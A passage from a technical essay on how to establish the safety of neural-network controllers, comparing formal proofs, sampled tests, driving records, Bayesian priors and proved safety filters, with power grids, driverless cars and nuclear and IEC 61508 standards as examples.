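∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes, so the condition means that motion at the edge of the set never points outwards. h must also be smooth and not flat at the edge. According to Wang and colleagues, the advantage of such certificates is that they can be checked at individual points, without reasoning about every possible trajectory.

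A barrier condition has to hold at every point on the edge of the safe set, because the share of the edge where it fails doesn't determine the share of runs that leave the set. If the condition holds on 99.9% of the edge but the controller tends to steer the system towards the remaining 0.1%, most runs could leave the set there.

### Certificates by proof and by sampling

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, built certificates both ways, for systems with continuous random noise. Each certificate is a neural network V that has to meet four conditions:

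- V is at least 0 everywhere.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least β in the unsafe region.
- V decreases on average at every state outside the goal and the unsafe region.

Since V starts at 1 or less and falls on average, the chance that it ever reaches β is at most 1/β. A valid certificate with β = 20 therefore proves that the system has at least a 95% probability of reaching its goal without entering the unsafe region. This probability holds within the model, where the noise follows a known distribution. It is not a confidence level, and obtaining it takes no test runs.

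The first method divides the state space into cells, bounds each condition over each whole cell, and trains the network until no cell can contain a violation. During training, it splits the worst cells and merges cells that pass easily. The second method checks the conditions at random states and adjusts only the last layer of V. This restriction makes the problem convex, so the scenario approach applies.

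The table gives average times for one family of test systems. The proofs established a success probability of 95%.

| State variables | Cells in the proof | Time for the proof | Time with 100,000 random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours | 3 seconds |
| 10 | Not run | Not run | 10 seconds |

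An earlier proof method ran out of memory with three variables. Kong and colleagues also trained controllers together with their certificates. The hardest case took about 23 hours. It was a three-variable model of the XV-15, a NASA aircraft whose rotors tilt for forward flight.

With confidence 1 − 10^-9, the conditions of the sampled certificates fail on at most 0.06% to 0.13% of states. Using a million samples made this bound ten times smaller and took at most 94 seconds. The sampled certificates had much higher values of β, corresponding to success probabilities of 99.9% or more.

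However, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge, those probabilities hold only if the conditions are also true on the small set of states that sampling can't exclude. The confidence of 1 − 10^-9 applies to the size of that set, and the paper gives no probability that the set is empty. A region can also be wide while taking up a small share of the volume. In ten dimensions, a cube half as wide as another has only about 0.1% of its volume. As with the water tank, the controller could steer many runs through such a region.

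Testers who want a bound on the failure probability p are better off sampling complete runs, which gives a bound whether or not a certificate exists. Checking a certificate's conditions at sampled states takes more steps and gives no bound on p unless someone also shows that runs avoid the unchecked states. These checks can still help find a good candidate for a proof. Ordinary training with penalties was not enough to produce such a candidate, since in every case study at least one sampled state broke a condition before the last-layer adjustment.

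### What a larger tested region costs

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) compares proof and sampling by the size of the region each can cover. It extends the method from *SMC-ES*, which alternates between training a network and testing it on random scenarios. Its two systems are a cart that balances a pole, with four state variables, and a quadrotor (a small four-rotor aircraft), with twelve.

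They first used a Lyapunov function and a linear model of each system, a cart and a quadrotor, to prove a region safe for a simple linear controller. They then trained a neural network on that region and enlarged the region step by step. At each step, the network had to pass a random test establishing with 99% confidence that its failure probability was at most 1%. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the proven one for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor.

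These ratios compare volumes, which grow quickly in high dimensions. The quadrotor's factor of 224 in twelve dimensions and the cart's factor of 6.14 in four dimensions both mean that each axis of the region became 57% longer on average. Curcio and colleagues chose a simple and fast proof method, so a more elaborate one might have certified a larger region to begin with.

The claims about the two regions also differ in several ways:

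| | Proven region | Tested region |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Linear | Neural network |
| Model | Linear approximation | Nonlinear simulator |
| Starting states covered | All | All but at most 1% by volume, at 99% confidence |
| Period | Unlimited | A fixed number of steps |

The quadrotor test does not rule out failures in up to 1% of the tested region, and that 1% is 2.24 times the volume of the proven region. The neural network could therefore fail from every starting state in the proven region without contradicting the test result. Such widespread failure is implausible, because successful runs pass through the central states on the way to a steady hover. A separate test of the proven region also found no failures, but it still does not rule out failures in up to 1% of that region. The proof rules out all failures there for the linear controller in its model.

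The 1% also depends on treating every starting state in the region as equally likely. In twelve dimensions, most of the region's volume lies near its edge, where a real aircraft might rarely be.

The claim for the larger region is weaker, but the proof is also limited because it uses a linear model that ignores part of the aircraft's real behaviour. The tests include the nonlinear motion that the simulator reproduces, so neither claim implies the other.

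### Outside the model and the stated conditions

Curcio and colleagues also tested the controllers on a real quadrotor. In still air, the linear controller with the proof flew through a series of waypoints, although more slowly than the two neural controllers. With a powerful fan blowing, the linear controller failed, while both neural controllers finished the course. The researchers attribute the failure to the wind combined with the difference between the linear model and the real aircraft. The proof was mathematically correct, but it did not cover the wind or that difference.

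Passing a random test in simulation didn't ensure success on hardware. One neural controller passed its test after the first stage of training but couldn't balance the real pole, while the version from the last stage could. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large tested region is essential for moving from simulation to reality. That may be right, but the later controllers had also trained for longer and on harder scenarios, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the region's size from that of the extra training.

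In power systems, a proof can also cover the wrong quantity. Giraud and colleagues tested a second design, in which the neural network predicts generator settings and a conventional solver calculates the resulting voltages and line flows. They proved that generator voltages on the 118-bus grid never leave their limits. The verification software can't trace bounds through the solver, so the proof leaves out line flows, and in the random tests this network overloaded lines. An operator who heard only that the network was "verified" might not realise that the proof did not cover overloads, the usual trigger of cascades.

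The networks that predict every voltage avoid this problem, but their predictions don't exactly match the demand they received as input. On the 793-bus grid, the active power that the predicted voltages would deliver to individual loads was off by about 15% on average, and the reactive power by about 28%. Most of these errors cancel out, and the total across the grid was within 3%. But a line-flow proof applies to the flows implied by the predicted voltages, which would differ from the flows on a real grid, where customers draw the power they actually want.

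The Danish proofs also stop at 100% of nominal demand, so they don't apply to an afternoon when one load reaches 101%.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216. If a network adds 16,777,216 to an input of 1 and later subtracts it, the exact output is 1, but the computed output is 0. A proof that the output is at least 1 would then hold for the mathematical network but not for the program that runs.

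Few networks contain numbers that large next to small ones, and rounding errors are usually tiny. They matter most when the proof succeeds by a very small margin or when later calculations magnify them. Giraud and colleagues describe lines with so little electrical resistance to changes in current that a voltage error of 0.01 units becomes a current error of about 50 units. At the same magnification, a rounding error of 10^-7 in the voltage becomes an error of 0.0005 units in the current, which a modest safety margin would cover. Engineers can account for rounding by proving a bound on the total rounding error and requiring the proof to succeed by a larger margin.

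Supporters of proof can reply that all of these gaps lie in written assumptions, which engineers can check one at a time. An operator can read from a meter whether demand is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, and can switch to a conventional controller when it isn't. A statistical bound depends on the operational distribution, which an operator can't read from a meter. An operator who sees an ice storm today can't tell from it whether such storms make up one scenario in 50 or one in 1,000.

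Being able to check a proof's assumptions is a real advantage when they concern demand, wind or the number of lines out of service. It helps less with the assumption that the equations describe the grid, because that assumption covers thousands of facts about individual machines. In Spain, many protection settings differed from the requirements before the 2025 blackout. An engineer could have compared any one of these settings with the model, but would first have had to think of checking it.

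Sampling has the same problem, because simulators depend on the same facts. But a simulator can include details, such as protection equipment and slow transformer controls, that current proof methods can't handle. Engineers who want a proof often have to accept a simpler model. Unless they can use a physical argument to limit how far that model differs from the real grid, they have to estimate the difference from a finite number of real events, which gives only a statistical bound.

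## Operating records and arguments that combine testing with proof

An operating record has no simulation gap, because every failure in it happened to real equipment. But it grows only as fast as the equipment runs, and serious failures are rare. Driverless cars, whose software relies heavily on neural networks, now have records long enough to bound the rates of some kinds of failure but not others.

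### Driving records

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show how safe they are. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as one trial, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

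Injury rates are much easier to bound because injuries are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The crash counts below follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The last column applies the Clopper–Pearson idea to these counts and assumes the human rate is known exactly.

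| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | Observed reduction | Reduction supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% | At least 87% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% | At least 78% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% | At least 80% |

Waymo still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them separately. Its total is close to RAND's requirement of 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. RAND's human death rate also includes freeways, whereas Waymo's comparisons cover only surface streets.

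There is less data for particular places and types of crash. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13. A driver with the human crash rate would have 9 or fewer about one time in six. Waymo (2026) reported in an earlier update that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, over which a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. A driver with that crash rate would have a 30% chance of having none.

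The human crash rates are uncertain too. US regulators estimate that about a third of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to compensate. It makes no correction for the other two outcomes, which probably understates its advantage there. Waymo takes its method from peer-reviewed work, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles, but the newer figures are the company's own.

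An outside study reached a similar conclusion, with a smaller margin. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to judge from each crash report whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They could calculate rates only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes but not miles, and the other companies did not publish their mileage.

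### What a software update does to the record

Those 271.3 million miles include driving by different versions of Waymo's controller. Waymo pools crashes across all its software releases because each release alone would have too few miles for firm comparisons.

Suppose one release drives 20 million miles without a serious-injury crash before the next release replaces it. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 0.15 such crashes per million miles, compared with a human rate of 0.21. The release's own record therefore supports a reduction of only 29%, while the pooled record supports 87%.

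A bad release would also be slow to show up in the pooled record. If a new version were as dangerous as an average human driver, it would have about one serious-injury crash in its first 5 million miles, and the overall reduction would fall from 95% to 93%.

The pooled record is better evidence about how Waymo builds and checks its software than about the version on the road today. Waymo uses it roughly that way. The company decides whether to release a version through a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, and treats crash rates as a check after release.

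An operating record would be much harder to build for a learned grid controller than for a fleet of cars, because an operator has only one grid from which to gather experience, not many cars at once. If the operator retrains the controller every year, each version has at most 52 weekly scenarios, and a year without a failure supports a 95% upper limit of 5.6% on the probability of failure in a weekly scenario. Experience with earlier versions is still useful, but using it requires a judgement about how well it applies to the current version.

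### Adding a prior belief

Bayesian inference makes that judgement explicit in the prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p.

Engineers can rarely defend a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, needs only a partial one, such as "we are 90% sure that this program never fails". Of the many complete priors consistent with that statement, the method finds and updates the one that gives the least favourable answer.

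Take a short hand-written program that returns a grid to a stored safe schedule. Engineers have proved it correct, and allowing for mistakes in the proof, they are 90% sure that p is exactly zero. They want to claim that p is at most 1%. The remaining 10% of their belief could lie anywhere above zero. Values below 1% would help the claim, and values far above 1% would probably have shown up as failures in testing. The worst place for the 10% is therefore just above 1%, where the program breaks the limit but has the best chance of passing the tests. After n scenarios without a failure,

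P(p ≤ 1%) ≥ 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99^n).

This reaches 95% after 75 scenarios and 99.5% after 299.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs. The last column gives the lowest possible probability that a program with no failures in n scenarios will have none in the next n.

| Prior probability that p = 0 | Clean scenarios needed for a 95% probability that p ≤ 1% | Lowest probability of another n clean scenarios |
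|---|---|---|
| 10% | 512 | 48% |
| 50% | 293 | 83% |
| 90% | 75 | 97% |
| 95% | 0 | 99% |

A prior belief saves few tests unless it is strong, and a weak one raises the number required above the usual 299. The last column shows a larger benefit. If engineers start by treating every value of p as equally likely, n scenarios without a failure give only about a 50% chance of another n without one. A substantial probability that the program is perfect raises that chance considerably. It also limits how far the chance can fall over a longer run, because a program with a 90% probability of being perfect has at least a 90% probability of never failing.

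Nobody could reasonably believe that a large neural network is perfect, but engineers might be 90% sure that its failure probability p is at most 0.1%, perhaps because earlier versions did well. The least favourable prior then puts 90% of the probability at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above 1%. Under that prior, it takes 83 scenarios without a failure to support the claim that p is at most 1%. However, this belief gives no positive lower bound on the probability that the controller never fails, because a controller that fails in 0.1% of scenarios will almost certainly fail eventually.

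Critics object that the prior determines the conclusion, and the bottom row of the table supports them. In that row, an engineer who starts out 95% sure the system is perfect can claim 95% confidence without running any tests.

The best reply is that a partial prior can be inspected. A regulator can ask how often comparable proofs have turned out to be wrong in service. A record of 29 comparable proofs, none of them wrong, supports a 90% belief at 95% confidence. A 99% belief would take 299 such proofs, and a 99.9% belief nearly 3,000. Under this method, a single real failure also reduces the probability of perfection to zero. This seems a good defence of priors around 90%, but not of priors near certainty, because nobody is likely to have a long enough record to support them.

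### Multiplying by the probability of imperfection

A probability of perfection is more useful when a proved program backs up an unproved one. Suppose a proved filter checks every action of a learned controller and can replace dangerous actions. Harm then occurs only if both fail in the same scenario.

If the controller and the filter each fail in 1% of scenarios, the probability that both fail is one in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. It is higher if the same scenarios are difficult for both. For example, if both fail in ice storms and nowhere else, they fail together in 1% of scenarios.

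Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 how to multiply without assuming that the two fail independently. They multiply the controller's failure probability by the probability that the filter is *imperfect*, meaning that it has any fault capable of causing a failure. A filter doesn't become imperfect when a storm arrives, because the fault is either in the program or not. In the worst case, an imperfect filter fails every time the controller does. Even then,

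P(both fail) ≤ P(controller fails) × P(filter is imperfect).

If a controller fails in 1% of scenarios and engineers are 90% sure that its filter is perfect, the probability that a dangerous action gets through is at most 0.1%. The filter can also cause harm by intervening when it shouldn't, for example by cancelling a switching action that would have relieved a line, so engineers have to bound the probability of those cases separately.

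The argument works only for a filter simple enough to have a real chance of being perfect. This is the main reason to keep the filter separate from the learned component it guards.

### A proved filter around an unproved network

*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* describes a filter of this kind in detail. It builds on model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. A conventional optimiser is slow at this, so a neural network proposes the plans. At every step:

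1. The network proposes a complete plan, for example the next 20 motor commands for a robot arm.
2. The filter simulates the plan in a model of the system. It checks that every state and command stays within its limits and that the plan ends in a terminal set, a region where a simple feedback rule can keep the system safe from then on.
3. The filter compares the plan's cost with that of a stored backup plan. If the new plan passes the safety checks and costs no more than a small tolerance above the backup, the filter adopts it. Otherwise it keeps the backup.
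4. The system carries out the first command. The rest of the adopted plan, with one command from the simple rule added at the end, becomes the next backup.

The safety proof starts from a safe plan. After the system carries out the plan's first step, the remaining steps are still safe, and the added command keeps the system inside the terminal set. So if a safe backup exists at the start, one exists at every later step. The proof holds whatever the network proposes, because the filter never adopts an unsafe plan.

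The researchers tested the method on a simulated quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle among obstacles and a robot arm. The networks broke a limit in 0.6% to 7.0% of runs without the filter and in none with it.

Sampling is then needed only to assess performance. For each robot-arm network, 3,000 random runs supported the claim, at 95% confidence, that the filter adopts at least 94.3% of proposals on average and that the running cost differs from the conventional optimiser's by at most 2.8% on average. Both bounds include a margin of about 2.5 percentage points for sampling error, which is precise enough for deciding whether the network is worth using.

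The filter's design strongly affects how often it intervenes. When each new plan had to have a cost-function value no higher than the backup's, the filter adopted only 4.4% of proposals for the robot arm. With the small tolerance, it adopted 97.1%. The safety proof held in both cases, so a controller can be safe even when it rejects almost all of its network's proposals.

The benefit of the network also depended on the quality of the first plan. When a conventional optimiser supplied a good plan, following it gave a control cost at most 1.59% higher than replanning with the optimiser at every step. On the robot arm, following it gave a slightly lower control cost than using the network. With a deliberately poor first plan, following it alone gave a control cost 71.3% higher than replanning on the arm, and the network reduced the excess to 5.3%. The network and filter together took about 0.4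 milliseconds per decision, compared with an average of 35 milliseconds for the optimiser.

A filter like this largely solves the problem of software updates, because the safety proof does not depend on the network and so remains valid after retraining. The old performance figures become obsolete, but only the intervention rate and the running cost need new tests.

The proof requires a safe plan at the start, and the researchers drew their test cases only from states where the optimiser had found one. A grid that has just lost two important lines may have no such plan. The proof also assumes that the terminal set has certain properties. The researchers established these for the vehicle and the arm, but only checked them numerically at many sample points for the quadcopter and the chain, so the guarantee for those two systems depends on an unproven assumption.

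### When the fallback uses a wrong model

The filter checks plans by simulating them, and in these experiments its model was identical to the simulated system. A real grid would differ from the model.

Suppose the backup plan is predicted to load a line to 97% of its capacity, but the model underestimates the load by 5 percentage points, so the line actually reaches 102%. The next state then differs from the one the backup plan was built for, so the plan's remaining steps may no longer be safe, and the network may not produce a better plan. The theorem rules this out only if the model is exact. In the experiments, the software would call the conventional optimiser once and record a failure if that found no safe plan either.

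As with a simulator's error, engineers can leave a margin, for example by having the filter reject any plan that loads a line above 95% of its capacity. The margin has to allow for errors that grow over the course of the plan. Twenty five-minute steps cover 100 minutes, and demand may drift from the forecast in that time. Wide margins leave line capacity unused and cause the filter to reject more proposals. They also help little with other kinds of error, such as when the model treats an open breaker as closed.

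A wrong model undermines the multiplication rule too. The rule is correct for given values of the two probabilities, but engineers are uncertain about both values, and the same mistake can raise both. Consider a grid model with a 1% chance of a serious error:

| | Model sound (99%) | Model seriously wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's failure probability | 1% | 50% |
| Probability that the filter is imperfect | 0.1% | 100% |
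| Upper limit on joint failure | 0.001% | 50% |

On average over both columns, the controller fails in about 1.5% of scenarios and the filter has a 1.1% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying these averages gives 0.016%, but the bottom row averages 0.5%, about 30 times as high. Nearly all of that 0.5% comes from the column where the model is wrong.

It therefore helps if the fallback depends on less information about the system than the controller does. Relays that disconnect an overloaded line respond to the measured current and need no model of the whole network. But each relay protects only its own equipment, and disconnecting lines can spread a cascade of failures. A grid also has no equivalent of a car pulling over, because supply has to match demand at every moment. The closest equivalent is automatic load shedding, which started as designed in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 but could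 not stop the grid from collapsing.

The operator can check the filter's model by comparing the line loads it predicts at every step with measurements taken a few minutes later. Unlike replays of past weeks, these comparisons cover the arrangements that the learned controller chooses. Errors within one week are likely to be related, so the amount of independent evidence still depends on the number of weeks rather than the number of steps. Even so, the operator would see a growing error or a rise in the filter's intervention rate long before a blackout.

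### What authorities accept

Nuclear regulators have accepted small random samples for decades. US rules require plant owners to analyse what happens if a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. Among other limits, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (1,204°C). For calculations that use realistic physics, the rules require a high probability of staying within the limits, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts 95% in its Regulatory Guide 1.157 (1989). In practice, analysts also require 95% confidence, which gives the "95/95" criterion.

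Analysts run the reactor accident simulation with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, such as the heat still coming from the fuel and the rate at which water carries it away. If the hottest of 59 runs stays below the temperature limit, they can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the simulated outcomes would too. Using the second-hottest run as the bound requires 93 runs and usually gives a less pessimistic temperature. Bounding three quantities jointly requires 124 runs by the usual formula.

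The 5% chance of exceeding a safety limit applies only after the pipe has broken. If such a break happens once in 100,000 years of operation, a break that leads to exceeding the limit happens at most once in 2 million years. Exceeding the temperature limit doesn't by itself release radioactive material, since other barriers remain. The inputs are physical quantities whose distributions engineers can support by experiment, and no opponent chooses them. Researchers have also compared the simulation programs with large-scale tests of cooling failures.

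A grid operator could use the same criterion for a rare disturbance. If a certain double outage happens once in ten years and the controller fails in at most 5% of its variations, it will fail this way at most once in 200 years on average. For ordinary scenarios that occur daily, a 5% limit would allow about 18 failures a year. The 59 runs would also give no protection against someone who chooses the worst variation.

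IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets much stricter targets. It grades safety functions into four levels. A function that works continuously may have up to 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour at the lowest level and up to 10^-8 at the highest. For a function needed no more than once a year, the highest level allows a failure probability of up to 10^-4 each time it is needed.

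Most software qualifies under IEC 61508 through prescribed development methods, such as reviews and coding rules, which suit programs that people can read. An annex to Part 7 of the 2010 edition also gives non-binding guidance on a statistical route for existing software. The test inputs must follow the distribution of real use, the runs must be independent, and the testers must be able to detect any failure. They need more than 100 test cases, and none may fail.

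At 95% confidence, the zero-failure formula requires about 30,000 demands without a failure to support the 10^-4 limit, which is practical in a simulator. For a function that works continuously, it requires about 34 years of operation without a dangerous failure for the lowest level and 34,000 years for the highest. A learned grid controller works continuously, so it could reach even the lowest level this way only by pooling operating time from many installations or relying on simulated time.

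The power industry is still writing its framework for AI on power grids. SAFERai.power, an initiative by the Electric Power Research Institute, was announced on 6 August 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. According to T&D World, it has more than 25 founding members, including utilities, grid operators, technology companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA, and NERC, the organisation responsible for North American reliability standards.

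EPRI's *SAFERai.power* outlines a risk file for each important use of AI, covering its purpose, limits, test results and the changes that should trigger a new assessment. Safeguards become stricter as a system gains authority to act without human approval. The planned protocols cover safe fallback behaviour and monitoring for drift. Vendors and utilities will supply separate evidence, because a sound product can still be unsafe with the wrong permissions or procedures. Passing a vendor's tests on one grid model would therefore not show that a product is safe for a utility with different lines and protection settings.

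The initiative has not yet published a maximum failure probability, confidence level or minimum number of test runs. EPRI schedules the test protocols for months 7 to 12 of the two-year programme, the first full version for months 13 to 18, and the complete open-source toolkit for 2028.
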